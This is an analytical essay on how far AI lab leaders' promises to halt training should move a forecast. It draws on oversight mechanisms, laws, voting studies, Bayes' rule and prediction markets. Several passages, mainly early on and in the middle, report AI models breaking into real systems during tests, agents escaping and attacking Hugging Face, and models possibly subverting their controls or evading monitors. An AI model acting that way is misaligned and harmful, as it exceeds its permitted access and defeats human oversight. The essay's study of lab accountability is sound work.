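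Having to show records to outside evaluators can help a company find problems even before the evaluators read them. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

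Evaluators can only check claims that somebody has made precisely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports, because companies seldom make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo is trying to supply such claims through its work at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A lab could promise to halt training if its evaluators reject a claim like this one, and that rejection would be far easier to check than a loss of faith.

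Without such a promise, a company can read a bad report and continue as before. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix the problems testers find. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

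### Who can let the company off

Boards and trusts have the authority that evaluators lack, although Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule its trust. OpenAI's non-profit parent has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025 in its dealings with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so removing it quietly would be awkward. But the power applies to releases, so it does not bind OpenAI to a statement like "we would stop", which is about development. A board may also be unable to make its decisions last, as in 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within a week.

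Laws can make a company's own rules enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. A company can also change its framework whenever it likes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause rule.

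Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. Any sensible company lawyer would probably have advised it, which is a problem for legislators who hope to make voluntary policies legally binding.

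Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable by criteria the companies write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company can leave the code but must still comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

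In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were considering three major AI proposals, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

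A forecaster can compare these devices by asking who could release the company and how quickly:

| Device | Who can waive or weaken it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader's public promise | The leader | At once |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Its board, after consulting the trust | As soon as the board can meet |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by ending or narrowing their access | When the agreement allows; one at OpenAI lasts four months |
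| Anthropic's trust | The founders and employees, voting together | After a stockholder vote |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI, if the two attorneys general let it | Probably months |
| SB 53 | The company, for its own framework; state legislators or Congress, for the law | At once for the framework; usually months for the law |
| EU code and AI Act | The company, for the code; EU legislators, for the Act | At once for the code; usually a year or more for the Act |
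| The three US bills | Nobody has to, since none is law | Not applicable |

Officials can also excuse a company from a law immediately by declining to enforce it. Even so, all the slow entries in the table require the agreement of someone outside the company.

### The case for keeping your hands free

Making a promise hard to abandon can be a mistake. In the 1920s, governments promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed rate, and treated the promise almost as a point of honour. When the Depression came, keeping it stopped them from loosening credit. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs (1985) compared European countries in the 1930s and found that those that abandoned the promise earlier generally recovered sooner.

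A lab could end up in a similar trap if it promised not to train past a certain point without a particular safeguard, and a rival's escaped agents then started attacking hospitals. The model that could best defend the hospitals might be the one the lab had promised not to finish. Researchers might also discover that the safeguard doesn't work and that a different one does. Amodei's defence of flexibility is strongest in cases like these, because nobody writing a rule in 2023 could have foreseen much of what happened in 2026.

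But Ulysses was tied up only for a short stretch of water, and the men who could untie him couldn't hear the song. A lab could copy both features by leaving its rules open to change while taking the decision away from the people under most pressure. It might let stricter rules take effect at once and make looser ones wait six months, unless the trust and an outside evaluator both agreed there was an emergency. Karnofsky worried that the old rule created pressure to find that a model was just below a threshold, and an evaluator with no stake in the company would feel less of that pressure.

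Six months is a long time in this industry, and a lab could needlessly lose its lead while waiting. The evaluator might also refuse a clearly needed change. Still, under a provision like this, the rule that Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026 would have stayed in force until late August. The company would have had to defend the change again after the July incidents.

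## How far a statement should move a forecast

No frontier lab requires itself to wait six months before loosening its safety rules, so a forecaster still has to decide how far a statement like "we would stop" should move a forecast. Elections are a good place to start, because thousands of people say beforehand whether they will vote and public records show who did.

### Bias and discrimination

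Forecasts can be biased (too high or too low on average), and they can discriminate poorly (fail to tell those who will act from those who won't). Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews from seven American surveys with voting records. Before the 2008 presidential election, 84% of respondents said they were almost certain to vote, and 84% voted, so their answers were about right on average. But 13% of those who were almost certain did not vote, and 55% of those who said they would not vote did vote.

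The calm students who considered telling their class a funny story made the opposite kind of error. Far more said they would do it than did, but nobody who had said no came forward, so their answers distinguished well between students who were more and less likely to do it.

A forecaster can correct a steady bias with arithmetic. If two and a half times as many people promise to do something as actually do it, she can divide the number of promises by two and a half. She can't correct poor discrimination this way, because if every lab leader says he would stop a dangerous system, she can't tell from their answers which of them mean it.

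The size of the bias also varies widely. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies comparing what people said they would pay for things, including public goods such as environmental protection, with what they actually paid. In the median comparison the stated sum was 1.35 times the real one, and in some it was many times larger. Paschal Sheeran (2002) reviewed research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, and found that typically 47% of people who intended to act did not. Only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway, so these intentions distinguished those who acted from those who didn't much better than the voters' answers did.

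Webb and Sheeran (2006) looked at 47 experiments that successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If lab leaders resemble these participants, someone who makes Amodei more determined to stop should expect his behaviour to change less than his intentions.

### When someone else's forecast is better

In a study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale, and they expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one. 43% did. Dunning writes in The Psychologist that the same pattern appears when people predict whether they will give money, cooperate with a stranger or vote. They consistently claim to be much more likely than their peers to do the decent thing.

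In later experiments (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about others were less biased than their predictions about themselves, but that their predictions about themselves were better at showing who would act. A forecaster can therefore use both, first estimating what most companies in Anthropic's position would do and then adjusting that estimate based on what Amodei says.

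According to The Psychologist, Emily Balcetis and Dunning suggest that the difference arises because people understand fairly well how a situation will influence their peers but don't apply this knowledge to themselves. This can't fully explain the difference, because students who imagined an offer to dance in public overestimated other people's willingness as badly as their own, presumably because they couldn't imagine how embarrassing it would feel to anyone.

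Acquaintances may predict a leader's actions better than either the leader or a stranger can. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people are the best judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while those who know them well are better judges of visible behaviour, such as assertiveness. Standing up to investors is visible behaviour, so a chief executive's former colleagues may know better than he does whether he would do it. Acquaintances can be wrong too, as OpenAI's directors apparently were about Mira Murati.

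Hearing someone speak can help even a stranger predict what they will do. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers describes two studies, with 4,463 and 3,064 people, in which telephone callers guessed whether the person they had just spoken to would vote. Fewer than half of those who said they would vote did. In the first study, those in this group whom callers rated "100% likely" to vote were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the callers had no training and were picking up signs of uncertainty and deception in people's voices. An unscripted interview with a lab leader might contain such signs, which an edited essay lacks, but chief executives get more practice than most voters at sounding certain.

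### When the record is better

Rogers and Aida also knew whether each person had voted in two earlier elections. The most revealing people are those whose answer contradicted their record:

| Election | Said yes, but had voted in neither earlier election | Said no, but had voted in both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President, 2008 | 65% voted | 76% voted |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 40% voted | 66% voted |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 56% voted | 82% voted |

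In all three elections, regular voters who said they would stay at home were more likely to vote than irregular voters who said they would turn out. The right-hand column covers only 70 to 122 people per election, but the differences are large. In 2008, people's voting records explained 10.8% of the variation in who voted, while their predictions explained 4.0%. Together they explained 12.3%, so the predictions added a little to the records.

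Reminding people of their record did not make their predictions about themselves more accurate. In Wisconsin, Rogers and Aida asked some voters to recall whether they had voted in April before predicting whether they would vote, and asked others for the prediction first. About 80% of each group predicted correctly. A journalist who reminds Amodei of the pause rule before asking about the next promise may therefore get the same answer as one who doesn't, so readers will have to weigh the record themselves.

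Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood (1998) reviewed many studies and found that past behaviour was the better predictor of things people do often in stable conditions, while intentions were better for things they do rarely or in changing conditions. A six-month halt would be very rare, and no lab has a record of one. The closest precedents are delays of a few weeks, which are better evidence about the next short delay than about a long one.

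Rogers and Aida suggest that some people who said they would not vote failed to foresee that campaigners and friends would later get them to the polls. OpenAI's position in June 2026, that companies acting alone should not decide such matters, went wrong for a similar reason. The company could hardly have anticipated that its own agents would attack Hugging Face in July.

### Bayes' rule

To turn evidence like this into a forecast, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule. In its odds form, the rule is:

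posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before she hears the statement, and the posterior odds are what her odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the statement is from a lab that will act on it as from one that won't. To turn odds back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds.

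The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab would stop frontier training for six months if its leaders concluded that its models were dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of the labs that would stop say in advance that they would, and that 60% of the labs that wouldn't stop say the same, because the statement is easy to make and sounds responsible. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. When a lab says that it would stop, the odds that it would rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

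A ratio of 1.5 is close to what Rogers and Aida's figures imply for voters. In 2008 and in New Jersey, people who went on to vote were 1.2 times as likely as nonvoters to have given the most confident answer. In Wisconsin, they were 1.6 times as likely. For the storytelling students the ratio was about 4, though only four of them told a story.

When most labs make a statement, refusing to make it can be much more informative than making it. In the invented example, 10% of the labs that would stop say nothing, compared with 40% of those that wouldn't. The ratio is 0.25, so silence lowers the forecast from 20% to about 6%. Similarly, in 2008 and in Wisconsin, nonvoters were more than four times as likely as voters to have said they would not vote.

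Now suppose the lab makes a sacrifice, such as handing control over training to an outside body. If 60% of the labs that would stop do this, but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 6, and the act alone raises the forecast from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 1.5 for the statement and 6 for the act gives odds of 2.25, or about 69%. This assumes that, within each group of labs, making the statement and doing the act are unrelated. If every lab that gives up control also says that it would stop, the statement adds nothing, and the forecast stays at 60%.

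The same mistake is easy to make with repeated statements. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of five essays by the same chief executive would go from 20% to 65%, despite learning little after the first essay.

Estimating how often an insincere lab would make the sacrifice is harder than the arithmetic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expects Amodei to honour his safety promises until superintelligence is perhaps a few months away, because breaking them sooner would lose trust for little gain. A leader who planned to break his promises at the end would have the same reason to keep them until then. If 30% of the labs that wouldn't stop also made the sacrifice, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and seeing a lab make it would raise the forecast only to 33%.

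### Why the premises do not fail separately

Another way to make a forecast is to multiply the probabilities of the five premises behind "we would stop." If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

People seldom estimate probabilities that way. They are more likely to consider each of the five premises separately, give each 80%, and multiply. This would be right only if the premises were independent. The chance that all five held would be 80% if they always failed together, and zero if no two ever did, because each would then fail in a different fifth of cases.

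At an AI company the premises probably tend to fail together, because a close race threatens most of them. It gives leaders reasons to change their minds, makes worrying test results easier to explain away, and strengthens the investors who want to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a lab has a comfortable lead half the time, and that all five premises then hold. The other half of the time it is in a close race, and each premise independently has a 60% chance of holding. Each premise then holds 80% of the time overall, and all five hold together 54% of the time, compared with 33% if they were fully independent.

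That is good news only if the lab has a comfortable lead. In the close race, the chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Multiplying the five 80% figures gives about 33%, which is too low overall but about four times too high for the close race, the situation that worries people most. It is safer to make one forecast for a lab that is ahead and another for a lab under pressure.

### Will Anthropic extend its delay?

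Forecasters can soon test their methods on Anthropic's postponed training run, now due to begin in January 2027. Outsiders can't see a training run begin, so the question should be whether Anthropic will have said publicly, by the end of February 2027, that safety or security work kept it from starting this run by 31 January. If Anthropic has said nothing by then, the answer counts as no.

There is a good deal of evidence that Anthropic will extend the delay. Amodei set a minimum of six weeks and no maximum, and said the company would postpone the run further if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other safety projects. Moving them back would take some effort, and some of them would presumably have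 worked on the new model.

Projects also tend to run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Protecting a model's weights from skilled hackers is no easier to schedule than a thesis.

Delaying the training run another month to keep a promise might also set the lab back only a little. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. By the same model, the 14-day waiting period would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a rapid acceleration of AI progress.

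One reason to expect a start in January is that Anthropic chose the month knowing how much work it had to do. In the autumn, OpenAI restarted training after 11 days, once it had repaired its sandboxes. OpenAI and Google released new models in November, and a longer wait would give them more time to pull ahead. Anthropic has also just raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and its new shareholders presumably expect a next model.

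Anthropic can also finish its security work on time by deciding that it has done enough. It has not published a test that its security must pass before training starts. It has twice found its own safety rules hard to meet and adjusted them, each time for fair reasons.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that there was little delay to extend, because Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the winter on their later training anyway. Someone replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. But a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule would not be fake, so insiders would have nothing to expose.

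There is perhaps a 50% chance that some of the planned work is unfinished at the end of January, lower than the record of student theses suggests because "January" leaves some slack. If some is unfinished, there is perhaps a 50% chance that Anthropic waits instead of starting anyway, and if it waits, an 80% chance that it says so in time. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of 20% that all three happen. The three probabilities are guesses, and a forecaster who thinks Anthropic would almost certainly wait could reasonably reach 35% or more.

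An extension would move the forecast more than a punctual start. Suppose there is a 20% chance, as before, that a lab would stop for six months, and that half of such labs would extend a delay like this one, compared with 15% of the others. An extension would then raise the forecast to about 45%, and a punctual start would lower it to about 13%. A punctual start is weak evidence because a careful company that finishes its security work on time ought to start training. It would be stronger evidence if the work were plainly unfinished, or if outside evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had met a standard it had written down beforehand.

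An extension would also be stronger evidence if Anthropic made it under pressure. If the company waits until March while losing customers to a rival's new model, that is better evidence of how it would act at a decisive moment than the same wait in a quiet month.

### What the betting markets expected

Traders bet on questions like these on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. They buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. One Kalshi contract pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* listed it at 10% in early June 2026.

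OpenAI paused training the following month. That looks like a yes under the contract's wording, as long as *The New York Times*, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, reported it. The 10% price may still have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But traders had exchanged only about $5,000 in total, so nobody stood to gain much by correcting a mistake. The rules in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* also bar anyone with inside information from trading, which excludes the people who would know most.

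In June, traders thought a pause by any of four companies within seven months was unlikely. By 10 October, they gave Anthropic alone a 40% chance of pausing within three weeks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). They had seen several real pauses in between, as well as Amodei's September essay, so it is hard to say how much they were responding to actions and how much to words. The delay that Amodei later disclosed began in November, too late to count for that contract.

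The wording of such questions matters a lot. Kalshi's 10% covered more than a serious halt, because two weeks without some kinds of training seems to be enough to count. A stricter question on Mantic requires a company to take a concrete step and name safety as its main reason, and it excludes statements about "prioritizing safety", but a short delay to one product would probably still count. A market on whether any lab will stop all frontier training for six months would be more useful for judging a leader's statement that "we would stop".

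### Forecasting from incentives

Someone who distrusts statements altogether can forecast from incentives, by asking what a company that cared only about money and its place in the race would do. The following table tries both methods on seven cases:

| Case | Forecast from statements | Forecast from money and rivalry | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Give the safety team its 20% | Use the chips for products | The team reportedly got far less |
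| Anthropic's pause rule | Keep it | Drop it before it becomes costly | Dropped it |
| The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic | Refuse | Give way | Refused |
| OpenAI after the July attack | Leave pauses to governments | Keep training | Paused for two weeks |
| OpenAI's Astra | Hold it back if it may be "Critical" | Release it | Delayed it by under four weeks |
| Google after Hassabis endorsed pacing | Slow down | Carry on | Released four models in seven weeks |
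| Anthropic's next model | Not delay alone, going by its June argument | Start on time | Delayed it by at least six weeks |

Predictions based on incentives were right in three cases, predictions based on statements were right in two, and both methods failed in the other two. The cases are few and famous, and it is easy to decide in hindsight what each method would have predicted. Hassabis, for example, never promised that Google would slow down. Still, the table gives little support to the cynical view that money explains everything the labs do.

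To predict honestly from incentives, a forecaster has to write down in advance what a company stands to gain and lose, including its reputation and its staff. If she can add incentives afterwards, she can explain any outcome. For example, someone defending the method could say that the table defines incentives too narrowly. OpenAI had good selfish reasons to pause after the July attack, because another escape might have brought lawsuits or a government ban, and Anthropic gained admirers by defying the Pentagon.

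Investors may also mind delays less than she assumes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. The shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, and if so, they might react very differently to six months.

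Duration seems to explain some of the pattern in the table. The three delays that a forecast based on financial incentives missed all lasted weeks, while the computing pledge and the pause rule could have burdened the companies for years. A forecaster should therefore start from incentives when predicting a halt of six months or more, and ask for strong evidence before moving far from them. For a delay of a few weeks, the company's recent behaviour is probably a better starting point.

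### Does discounting promises discourage them?

If a sincere promise to stop moves a forecast only from 20% to 27%, lab leaders may see little reason to make one. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on companies getting credit for responsible behaviour. If the public dismissed every commitment, companies would lose that credit and might stop making commitments.

But believing every promise would also make promises worthless. In the invented example, 60% of the labs that would not stop say they would. If saying so reliably won customers and calmed legislators, these labs would learn to say it as often as the honest ones. Once 90% of both groups said it, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a forecaster would learn nothing from the statement. Honest leaders benefit when people are hard to convince, because they can provide kinds of evidence that bluffers can't.

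By Bayes' rule, a statement should move a forecast more if a lab that didn't mean it would be less likely to make it than a lab that did. "We would stop" should move a forecast only slightly, because almost anyone could say it. Suppose a lab promised instead to halt training within a day if METR reported that its models were evading their monitors, and to let METR announce the result. A lab that had no intention of stopping would be much less likely to make that promise, so the promise should move a forecast much further. Leaders who want more credit can get it by making statements that a less serious rival would find awkward to copy.

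A statement can be useful without being a good forecast, because employees can quote it in an argument and legislators can write it into a bill. Without one, people have to appeal to what a lab would have said. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, for example, argues that labs should act on the commitments they would have made a few years ago. One is to pause if AI showed signs of deceiving people, a condition the paper says has now been met or nearly met. A company can easily deny that it would have made such a commitment, which it can't do with a rule it published.

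The objection applies most to people who criticise only broken promises. Anthropic wrote down a demanding rule, dropped it publicly and was heavily criticised, while labs that had never promised as much attracted less attention. An executive watching this could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. A forecaster can avoid encouraging silence by also lowering the forecast for labs that say nothing. In the invented example, a lab that won't say whether it would stop is given a 6% chance of stopping, compared with 27% for a lab that says it would.
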